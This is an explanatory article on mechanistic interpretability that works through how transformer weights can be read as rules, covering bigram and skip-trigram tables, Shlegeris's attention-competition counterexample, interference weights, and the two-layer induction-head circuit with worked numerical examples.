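# Extracting rules from transformer weights: what induction heads and other circuits explain

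## What would it mean to take rules out of a transformer's weights?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other large language model. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are matrices containing billions of numbers in a modern model. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the predictions improve. Nobody writes in a grammar or a list of facts, yet the finished model makes verbs agree with their subjects, adds numbers and completes stock phrases, so something in the weights plays the role that written rules play in an ordinary program.

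Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a transformer's weights compute. One of the field's hardest questions is whether that computation can be written as rules that a person can read, check and trust. What it would take to write such rules depends on how a transformer uses its weights to make a prediction.

### One sentence through a transformer

Given the prompt "Keep that in", a decent model should rank "mind" highly as the next word. The text first becomes three tokens, which are words or word fragments from the model's fixed vocabulary. The description below covers a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

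**Embedding.** The matrix W_E holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up the three tokens gives three vectors, each a few hundred numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors are the initial values of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information.

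**Attention.** An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q. It multiplies the vector at every available position by W_K to get a key, k, and by W_V to get a value, v. The attention weight that position t gives to position s is then

A(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d_head)

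where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that at the position of "in" the scaled scores are 3 for "Keep", 1 for "that" and 0 for "in" itself. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the weights come to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head averages the three value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at "in". That vector started out with nothing in it about the rest of the sentence. Now it carries something about "Keep".

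The four matrices act only in two pairs. The product of W_Q and W_K, called the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product of W_O and W_V, called the OV circuit, determines how attending to a position affects the output. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separate from what it does with that information, so researchers can study each alone.

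**MLP.** After the attention heads comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at one position without looking at other positions. It computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the vector in the residual stream and b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets. W₁ stretches h into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The function σ acts on each entry separately (in the original design it turns negative entries into zero), and W₂ brings the list back to its former length. The entries of the long list are the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information between positions while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

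Attention and MLP layers alternate, 96 times in GPT-3. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the final vector at "in" into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the software selects "mind", it appends the token to the text and runs the process again.

Real models also rescale the vector before each component, but both of these works leave this step out of their notation because most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices. If we ignore this step, the final vector is the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP. Unembedding is a single matrix multiplication, so the logit for "mind" is a sum with one term per component. This is a large part of why people think the model might be divided into separate parts.

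### The comparison with a compiled program

A compiled program, or binary, contains machine instructions without the names, comments and structure of the source code. Reverse engineering means working back from the binary to source code that people can read. Elhage and colleagues (2021) set out to do the same for transformers. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of that paper, extends the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, where the weights are the binary and the architecture is the virtual machine that runs it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes the fullest version of the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

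Olah himself brings out a weakness in the analogy in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Software engineers go from a goal to source code and then to a binary, but training goes from a goal straight to weights. Since a transformer never had source code, its weights may not contain a tidy program to recover. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They argue that the project is intractable without this assumption.

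Researchers studying a transformer have advantages that biologists usually lack. They know every weight exactly, can repeat every experiment perfectly, and can change any number inside the network at any time. They have full access to the network, but it is still difficult to understand.

Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the phrase. The term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts about image models that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification but don't explain the processing in between. The meaning has since loosened. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses: research into the causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that describes a network's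 internals, any work from a particular community with roots in AI safety, and all interpretability research. Only the causal sense is much help for extracting rules, because a rule that merely correlates with what happens inside a network may play no part in producing the answer.

The goal of fully reverse engineering a network has lost some support. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with a more direct bearing on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, whose team had long made full understanding of a network's mechanisms its main aim and now favours work that could pay off within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency, because newer models do more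 of their reasoning without writing it down and their developers need ways to catch misbehaviour now. This urgency justifies working on other problems first, but it doesn't show that the rules are missing.

### Circuits, programs and rules

People who say they have "reverse engineered" some behaviour may have produced any of three quite different things.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable part of its behaviour. For "Keep that in", the circuit might be the embedding of "Keep", one head that attends from "in" back to "Keep", and the path from that head to the unembedding. Someone can identify the right circuit without knowing what information passes between its components.

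A program is a sequence of steps that runs on any input of the right kind. For example, a program could find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Given the sequence A B C A B, this program predicts C, and it works just as well for tokens that have never appeared together before. Attention heads that do roughly this are called induction heads. A program can be written in English, in an ordinary programming language, or in a language such as RASP, whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do.

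A rule is a statement, in words or symbols, that a particular output follows from a particular condition, for a stated range of inputs. For example, in ordinary English prose, if "keep" occurs earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more probable as the next token. The rule does not describe the steps that produce this output or where in the network they occur.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) distinguishes two strategies for extracting rules. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit and then interprets it, while "what-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network's activations for a place where it might be running. When incomplete, the first typically produces a list of important heads without explaining what they do, and the second produces a neat algorithm that fits the network only loosely.

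### Features and interventions

A rule's condition has to correspond to something inside the network. The usual candidate is a feature, a direction in the network's activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input, such as "the word 'keep' came earlier". The further the current activation vector points along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues require both that the direction correl
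ates with the property and that pushing the activations along it changes the behaviour that goes with the property.

Researchers look for directions rather than single numbers because single coordinates in the residual stream have no special standing. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons are different, because σ acts on each of them separately. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but many seemed not to. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

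The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions, so the features overlap. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles but far more at nearly right angles, and a network could use those with some interference between features. If so, nobody can read the condition of a rule off one neuron. Researchers first have to separate the features, usually by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into parts.

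Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it was strongly challenged in late 2026. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original circuits research, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues misread their best examples. He says that in preliminary audits of one language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model, and its prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about a password cracker (John the Ripper)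 and one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees about the neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is tighter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. The number may matter more for rule extraction, because a prediction that depends on a great many neurons does not automatically have a short description, even if every neuron has one.

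Two kinds of experiment test whether a component matters. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, to see what the model then fails to do. The removal of weak activations by Tigges and colleagues was an ablation. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another to test what it causes. Run the model on "Put that in" and save the output of one head at "in". Then run it on "Keep that in", but swap in the saved output. The effect of the head is

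effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the behaviour, here the logit for "mind". A large drop means that what the head brought over from "Keep" was helping to produce the answer. A small drop is harder to read, because networks often have redundant paths, and another component may supply the same information when the first one fails. Researchers therefore also run the test the other way round, disrupting everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit alone is enough.

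### Statements and skills

Declarative knowledge is held as a statement that different procedures can look up, combine or report. Someone who knows that the train leaves at 9:40, for example, can tell a friend, set an alarm by it or work out when to have breakfast. Procedural knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, is held as a way of doing something. It is used by running it and isn't necessarily stated anywhere. The closest parallel in the early transformer work is Elhage and colleagues' remark that one-layer models amount to look-up tables, while two-layer models are much more like "a computer program running an algorithm". The match is loose, because a researcher who prints out a table from inside a network can read it as a set of statements, but the network itself may be able to use it only by running. Extracting a rule therefore gives the reader declarative knowledge without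 establishing what kind of knowledge was in the weights.

### Four tests for an extracted rule

A researcher who extracts a rule from a transformer's weights can ask four questions about it. Does the rule give the same outputs as the network? Does the network compute the answer that way? Can a person follow the rule? Which inputs does it hold for?

Matching outputs is the easiest to check, because one can run the rule and the network on the same inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness. A rule short enough to be useful rarely matches the network perfectly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

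Even a perfect match in outputs would not show that the rules and the network use the same method. One program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both print 5050. In the vision scientist David Marr's terms, they are the same at the computational level (the goal) but differ at the algorithmic level (the steps). Telling them apart requires looking at the intermediate values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness therefore requires the values that an explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the network's activations there. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they also require an explanation to refer to real entities in the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that could fail. It is uncertain how far these requirements narrow the range of possible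 explanations. In experiments, Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that aligned causally with the same network.

Whether a person can follow a rule depends only partly on its length. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it but doesn't help anyone understand that document. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this in practice by showing people the explanation, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and checking how much better they do than people without it. Such studies are expensive, and a rule that is clear to a specialist may be too hard for everyone else to follow.

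A rule also needs a stated range of inputs. The rule about "keep" and "in" works well on essays and speeches, but in a cookbook, "Keep it in" is more likely to lead to "the fridge". Without a stated range, the rule would look wrong there, although it may describe one head correctly and miss another that has a stronger effect. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness only relative to a particular distribution of inputs. Rewording the prompts is an easy way to start looking for the limits of the rule's range. These limits matter most for circuits that researchers trace on a single prompt, a common practice with large models, because such a trace is evidence only about that prompt until someone tries others.

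## Can rules be read straight off the weights of the smallest models?

Rules should be easiest to extract from the smallest transformers, which have few components and few ways for them to interact. Elhage and colleagues started with models that have no MLPs and at most two layers of attention. For models with zero or one layer, they could multiply the weight matrices together, without running the model on any text, to get tables whose rows and columns are tokens. The entries look a lot like rules, but researchers disagree about how far they can be read as rules.

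### No layers: a table of word pairs

A zero-layer transformer looks up the vector for the current token and unembeds it immediately:

logits = W_U W_E x

Here x is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current token. Nothing moves information between positions, so the prediction can depend only on that token. The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for every current token and a row for every possible next token. Training pushes each entry towards the logarithm of the probability that the row's token follows the column's token, up to a constant for each column, which the softmax cancels. A pair of neighbouring tokens is called a bigram, so this is a bigram table. A large entry for "Obama" in the "Barack" column can be read directly as the rule that "Obama" is more probable after "Barack".

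With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. But a typical model in this study had vectors of 768 numbers, so W_U and W_E together hold only about 77 million numbers. The table has a rank of at most 768, so every column is a mixture of the same 768 columns. It can only approximate the real bigram statistics, and a change that improves one entry will usually disturb others.

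Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out where such entries come from. They studied attention-only transformers early in training, starting from weights near zero. After s steps at learning rate η, the matrix that produces the logits is close to sηB, where

B(i, j) = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i) / |V|

and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The first term is how often the pair i, j occurs in the training text, and the second subtracts what one would see if every token were equally likely to follow i. So the early table is more or less a count of pairs. Since P(i) multiplies everything, common tokens get their entries first, and a rare token such as "Barack" has to wait for its sharp prediction. (This analysis uses vectors as long as the vocabulary, which avoids the rank problem.)

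### One layer: the path expansion

Write W_OV for a head's OV circuit and A_h(t, s) for the attention weights of head h. In a one-layer attention-only model, the final vector at position t is the current token's embedding plus whatever the heads bring over:

W_E x_t + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(t, s) W_OV W_E x_s

Multiplying by W_U gives the logits, again as a sum of separate terms:

logits at t = (W_U W_E) x_t + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(t, s) (W_U W_OV W_E) x_s

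Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first term is the direct path, the same bigram table as before. In the second, W_U W_OV W_E is an expanded OV table, which lists how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Expanding the QK circuit in the same way gives

score(t, s) = x_tᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) x_s / √d_head

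and the bracket is a table of how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. The formula leaves out position, which also affects the scores, and a small number of heads in these models attend mainly by position, for instance to the previous token.

Each head has two of these tables, so a model with 12 heads has 24, plus the one for the direct path. Together they contain about 62 billion entries, all generated by roughly 79 million weights. The heads' tables are more constrained than the bigram table. Elhage and colleagues typically gave each head query, key and value vectors of only 64 numbers, so no head's table can have a rank above 64.

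### Reading skip-trigrams from the tables

Reading a rule from a head starts with choosing an earlier token A. The QK table shows which current tokens B attend strongly to A, and the OV table shows which next tokens C become more probable when B attends to A. The three tokens form a skip-trigram, "A ... B, then C", in which any amount of text can separate A from B.

*A Mathematical Framework* presents many of these rules, found by searching for large entries. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a reader's summary of that work, goes through one example. When the earlier token is "perfect", the current tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" attend to it strongly. Attending to it mostly raises the logit of "perfect" and, to a lesser degree, those of "super", "absolute" and "pure".

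| Earlier token | Current token | Next token that becomes more probable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | is | perfect | Words recur within a text |
| lambda | dollar sign and backslash | lambda | LaTeX code for the Greek letter |
| Ralph | R | alph | The name splits in two when no space precedes it |
| Israel | K | nes | Israel's parliament is the Knesset |

The rule in the third row can't be predicted from knowledge of English alone, because it depends on a quirk of the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokeniser usually treats a word and the space before it as one token. There is no space after an opening quotation mark, so the tokeniser splits an uncommon name like "Ralph" there into "R" and "alph". The head attends from "R" back to the full name and makes "alph" more likely as the next token.

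Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, which means making whatever token they attend to more probable. Elhage and colleagues estimated how many heads copy from the eigenvalues of each OV table. A positive eigenvalue corresponds, roughly, to a set of tokens that raise one another's logits. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads copied to a significant degree. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should be copying. Still, "raise whatever token the head attends to" is a much better rule than 50,000 separate entries, and it is about the only such summary the researchers found.

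Individual entries in the tables are also hard to interpret. Adding the same number to all of one current token's QK scores changes nothing after the softmax, so scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. An entry can also be near zero because another head already has the same effect. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They see no algorithmic mystery left, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind at once.

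### Why "keep ... in mind" also produces "keep ... in bay"

Suppose a head has learned two phrases, "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The current token, "in" or "at", determines how much attention goes to "keep". The OV circuit has no access to the current token, so it can produce only one list of changes for "keep", scaled up or down by the amount of attention.

With invented numbers, let "in" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.8 and "at" a weight of 0.5, and let the OV entries for "keep" be +3 for "mind" and +2 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

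| Current token | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| at | 1.5 | 1.0 |

All four numbers are positive, so a head that promotes the two real phrases has to promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" as well. It even favours "mind" over "bay" after "at", since the ratio between the two columns is the same in every row. Elhage and colleagues write the restriction as

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

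where a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the next. They call the unwanted phrases bugs and report seeing them frequently, though they didn't measure how much the bugs cost the model. The whole model need not make the mistake in its output. The bigram table can lower "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at", and other heads can help.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, treat this as a general property of attention. They describe a layer as adding up pairwise effects, where the strength of each effect depends on two tokens and its content depends on only one of them. Their proposed module, HyperAttention, handles three tokens jointly. They also prove that a simplified attention layer without softmax needs vectors as long as the vocabulary to represent every such set of pairwise effects exactly. A model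 with 768 dimensions for 50,000 tokens has to approximate some of these sets.

A faithful list of what this head does has four entries, two sensible phrases and two nonsensical ones. Listing only the sensible phrases would describe English rather than the head's behavior.

### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot handle

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, raised a more basic objection. He accepted that the bigram table can be taken from the weights, but he and some other readers had understood Elhage and colleagues to mean that a one-layer model is mathematically the same thing as a bigram table plus a set of skip-trigrams. He showed that this is false with a task that has only four strings:

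- A C Q T
- A D Q F
- B C Q F
- B D Q T

The model receives the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. The current token is always Q, so it doesn't help. Half the strings that begin with A end in T and half in F, and the same goes for B, C and D, so no single earlier token changes the odds.

Adding up several skip-trigrams doesn't help either. Suppose that A, B, C and D each contribute a fixed amount, a, b, c or d, to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and that Q contributes q. Getting all four strings right requires

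a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding up the first line gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0. Adding up the second gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, so no choice of amounts can satisfy both.

Two attention heads in a single layer can solve it. Shlegeris gave them these scores and effects when attending from Q:

| Token | Head 1 score | Head 1 effect | Head 2 score | Head 2 effect |
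|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | none | 100,000 | none |
| B | 100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |

In the string A C Q, A and Q have very negative scores in head 1, so nearly all of that head's attention goes to C and it raises T. Head 2 puts all its attention on A and adds nothing, so the model predicts T. With A D Q, head 1 attends to D and raises F, while head 2 still attends to A. If the string begins with B, the heads swap roles. Head 1 attends to B and adds nothing, while head 2 raises F for C or T for D. The model predicts the correct answer for all four strings.

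This works because attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. Someone reading skip-trigrams off the tables would miss this. They would find "C ... Q, then T" in head 1 and "C ... Q, then F" in head 2, and might conclude that C has no net effect. The tokens with the largest scores in both heads would look irrelevant because they add nothing to the output themselves, but they switch the heads off by drawing attention away from other tokens.

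Shlegeris suggested how this might happen in a real language model. A head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles could attend strongly to Python keywords and add nothing to the output when it does. Its skip-trigrams would still be in the weights, but they would have little effect in a Python file. Giving the rules longer conditions doesn't remove the problem. The softmax divides by a total over every available token, so for any fixed number of tokens per rule, he argued, a one-layer model can compute something those rules cannot.

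Elhage and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the available tokens. Their main text separates the two circuits with a thought experiment: run the model, save the attention patterns, then hold them fixed. The logits are then a sum over tokens. But the saved patterns come from one text, while a rule should apply to many.

### Do trained models do this?

Shlegeris set his scores by hand, though he thought training would probably find such a solution easily. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained one-layer model with two heads. The model received two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, followed by a 0, and had to give the output assigned to that pair. It learned to do so perfectly. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other usually had the reverse order (1, 4, 3, 2).

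Each head's output also reflected what its attention ruled out. Given 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which can only happen if there is no 2, so it raises the outputs for 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4, but not 3 with 2. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the outputs for 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4. The correct pair, 3 with 4, is the only one that both heads raise. When the query and key vectors had fewer than three numbers, the heads sometimes split their attention in ways that were much harder to follow.

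*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) cites Shlegeris's argument and offers another trained example. The model sees two names and then a repeat of one of them, and must give the name that occurs only once. A one-layer model with two heads was always right, while a model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%. Simple additive rules can solve this task if they can use positions, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a rule that gives 2 points to the name in each of the first two positions and subtracts 1 from the name in the third scores the unrepeated name highest.

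There is little evidence for ordinary text. Shlegeris reported that participants in a Redwood research programme had tested the approximation on language models and found it fair but not excellent.

### Competing rules, and whether the data may count

Chris Olah welcomed the example in the comments and said he hadn't realised that competition for attention could produce this behaviour, but he didn't think it made skip-trigrams the wrong unit. He compared them to proteins, which have a measurable tendency, or affinity, to bind to particular other proteins. A protein with a high affinity can block one with a lower affinity. Biologists still treat affinities as meaningful, but they also consider which proteins are present together. On this view, a QK score is an affinity, and the four-string heads contain several skip-trigrams, some of which block others.

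The two agree that the tables and the softmax together reproduce the model exactly, and that a list of skip-trigrams alone does not. They disagree about what it takes to understand a table entry. For Shlegeris, a parameter is understandable only if one can tell what it does without studying the other parameters or the data, and the score for B in head 1 fails that test. He concluded more generally that interpretability researchers should accept that a model's internals are closely connected to the text it processes, and should use that text.

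Olah accepted data as an aid, much as a programmer watches a program run, but objected to explanations that hold only on that data. His main concern is whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training, and an explanation that fails there is of little use for judging that. He recalled a casual early look at how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic prompts. It produced a neat partial explanation, which no longer held when he went back to the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

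Olah has a good point about safety, but newer work by his colleagues suggests that the weights alone are an even worse guide than Shlegeris's example implied. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP, and expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. In the direct path, the token "IN" connects most strongly to "utions", a pair that never occurs in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

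The direct path is the bigram table, which everyone had agreed could be read. It has no attention, so competition can't be the explanation. The likely cause is the table's low rank. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions and found unwanted connections between them, which they call interference weights. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful connections were positive again, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first copy.

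To find the entries that matter, Turner and colleagues ranked them by their estimated effect on the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text. This ranking moves "utions" far down the list for "IN" and puts "T" and "E" at the top, which makes sense because "IN" appears mostly inside capitalised words. Removing the 70% of all connections with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3.

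The choice of data therefore changes the list of rules. The rule "After 'IN', raise 'utions'" is true of the network on every input. It can be left out of a list meant for ordinary text but may be needed to predict the network's behaviour on strange inputs.

### What an accurate rule list would contain

Shlegeris's example does not show that rules are impossible. His first head follows a short list, provided that the order counts:

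1. If B occurs earlier, change nothing.
2. Otherwise, if C occurs earlier, raise T.
3. Otherwise, if D occurs earlier, raise F.

The first line has no effect on the output, but it has to stay in the list because it is an exception to the other two. The list must also state which inputs it covers. Lines 2 and 3 can go in either order here because C and D never appear together in the four strings. If both appeared after an A, they would tie, the head would split its attention equally between them, and the pushes towards T and F would cancel out.

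Most heads concentrate their attention less, so a strict order only approximates what they do. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much attention, and one whose score is 5 higher gets about 148 times as much. An accurate rule would need numerical priorities, and the reader would have to do some arithmetic to apply them. The rule would also have to account for repetition, because a second copy of a token changes little if the first already had nearly all the attention, but almost doubles the effect if the first had very little.

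Listing the rules one head at a time may also divide them wrongly. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared attention features that could draw on several heads with features tied to one, using an 18-layer model. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found signs that where a feature attends is linked to what it moves, which suggests studying the QK and OV circuits together.

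Length is another problem. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit from their tiny model's helpful connections would take about 2.4% of all the connections, or some 8 million entries. This is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

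## How does an induction head work, step by step?

Every rule in the one-layer tables is specific to particular tokens, which is one reason a full list is so long. With a second layer of attention, a transformer can learn a rule that applies to tokens in general. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text, B becomes more probable the next time A appears. Researchers write this as [A][B] ... [A] → [B].

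For example, a tokeniser may split the surname "Dursley" in the Harry Potter books into "D", "urs" and "ley". In general, "ley" is unlikely to follow "urs", but once the name has appeared, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "ley" each time "urs" comes up again.

### Two heads, one in each layer

The head has to attend from the current A to B, the token right after the earlier A, because copying from the earlier A would only give "A" again. But B's own vector contains nothing about the token before it, so the head can't find the right B.

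The circuit that Elhage and colleagues found solves this with two heads:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it, and adds a version of that earlier token's vector to the residual stream. The position of B now holds B together with a tag for A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the tags. The query matches the key at B's position, so the head attends there.
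3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of B.

The tag and the token have to lie in different directions in the residual stream, so that W_K can pick out the tag while W_V picks out the token. If A hasn't occurred before, no tag matches. The induction heads in this model then attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing to the output.

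### The circuit as a matrix product

Write W_OV¹ for the OV circuit of the previous-token head and W_QK² for the QK circuit of the induction head. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous position, the residual stream at position s after the first layer contains

W_E x_s + W_OV¹ W_E x_{s−1}

The induction head computes its keys from this sum. With the current token x_t on the query side, its attention score is

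score(t, s) = x_tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK² (W_E x_s + W_OV¹ W_E x_{s−1}) / √d_head

The part with x_s is the same kind of score that a one-layer model has. The part with x_{s−1} is new:

x_tᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E) x_{s−1} / √d_head

The bracket is again a table of tokens against tokens, but it now compares the current token with the token just before position s. For induction, the entries on its diagonal should be large, since those are the cases where the two tokens are the same. (The current position has first-layer outputs as well, which this formula leaves out.)

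Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head feeds into the keys of another. In Q-composition and V-composition, it feeds into the queries and values instead. To check their account, they computed the eigenvalues of the matching table above and the OV table for each induction head. The eigenvalues of both were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if one table matches equal tokens and the other copies them. They had selected these heads for their strong composition, which didn't guarantee positive eigenvalues.

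### The sequence A B C A in numbers

Suppose a matching tag scores 2 and everything else scores 0 (these numbers are invented). The current token is the A in position 4.

| Position | Token | Tag | Score | Attention | Attention if a match scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | B | A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |

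Since e² is about 7.39, position 2 gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 3), or about 71% of the attention. The head copies a blend of 71% B, 19% A (from two positions) and 10% C. If the score were 10 instead of 2, the blend would be almost entirely B.

The exact rule is the limit of this calculation as the matching score goes to infinity. A real head has a finite score, and how close it gets also depends on the length of the text. If n other positions score 0, a match with score β gets

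e^β / (e^β + n)

of the attention. With a score of 10 and 10,000 other positions, that is only 0.69. To keep its share constant, the score has to grow with the logarithm of n. A rule that looks exact on short prompts could therefore become much weaker on long ones, with no change in the weights.

Repeated matches are another complication. In A B A B A C A, two Bs and one C have come after an A. All three positions score the same, so however large that score is, the Bs get two thirds of the attention and the C gets one third. A program that always uses the most recent match would predict C. To behave like that program, a head would also have to favour recent positions.

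### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the attention score for a position depends on the current token, the token at that position and where the two are. It can't depend on the token just before that position. A head in such a model can complete "Ralph ... R" with "alph" only because the single token "Ralph" contains both halves of the pattern.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a version of this for any number of heads working together. Their strict definition of the task requires the model to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For a one-layer transformer to do this on every sequence of length n, the product of its number of heads, vector length and bits of precision per number must grow at least in proportion to n. With two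 layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

The proof uses a puzzle about communication. Alice has a string of bits, say 1, 0, 1, and Bob wants to know one of them, say the second. Between them they write

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

Alice's bits are in positions 2, 4 and 6. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. A model that solves the induction task outputs Bob's answer, 0, at the final question mark.

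In a one-layer model, each head's output there is a weighted average over the sequence. Alice's tokens contribute only a few sums to this average, and these are the same wherever Bob puts his first question mark. So Alice could send him just those sums, and he could do the rest of the model's calculation himself. Since he could recover any of her bits this way, the sums must contain at least as much information as her whole string. A longer string therefore needs more heads, longer vectors or more precise numbers.

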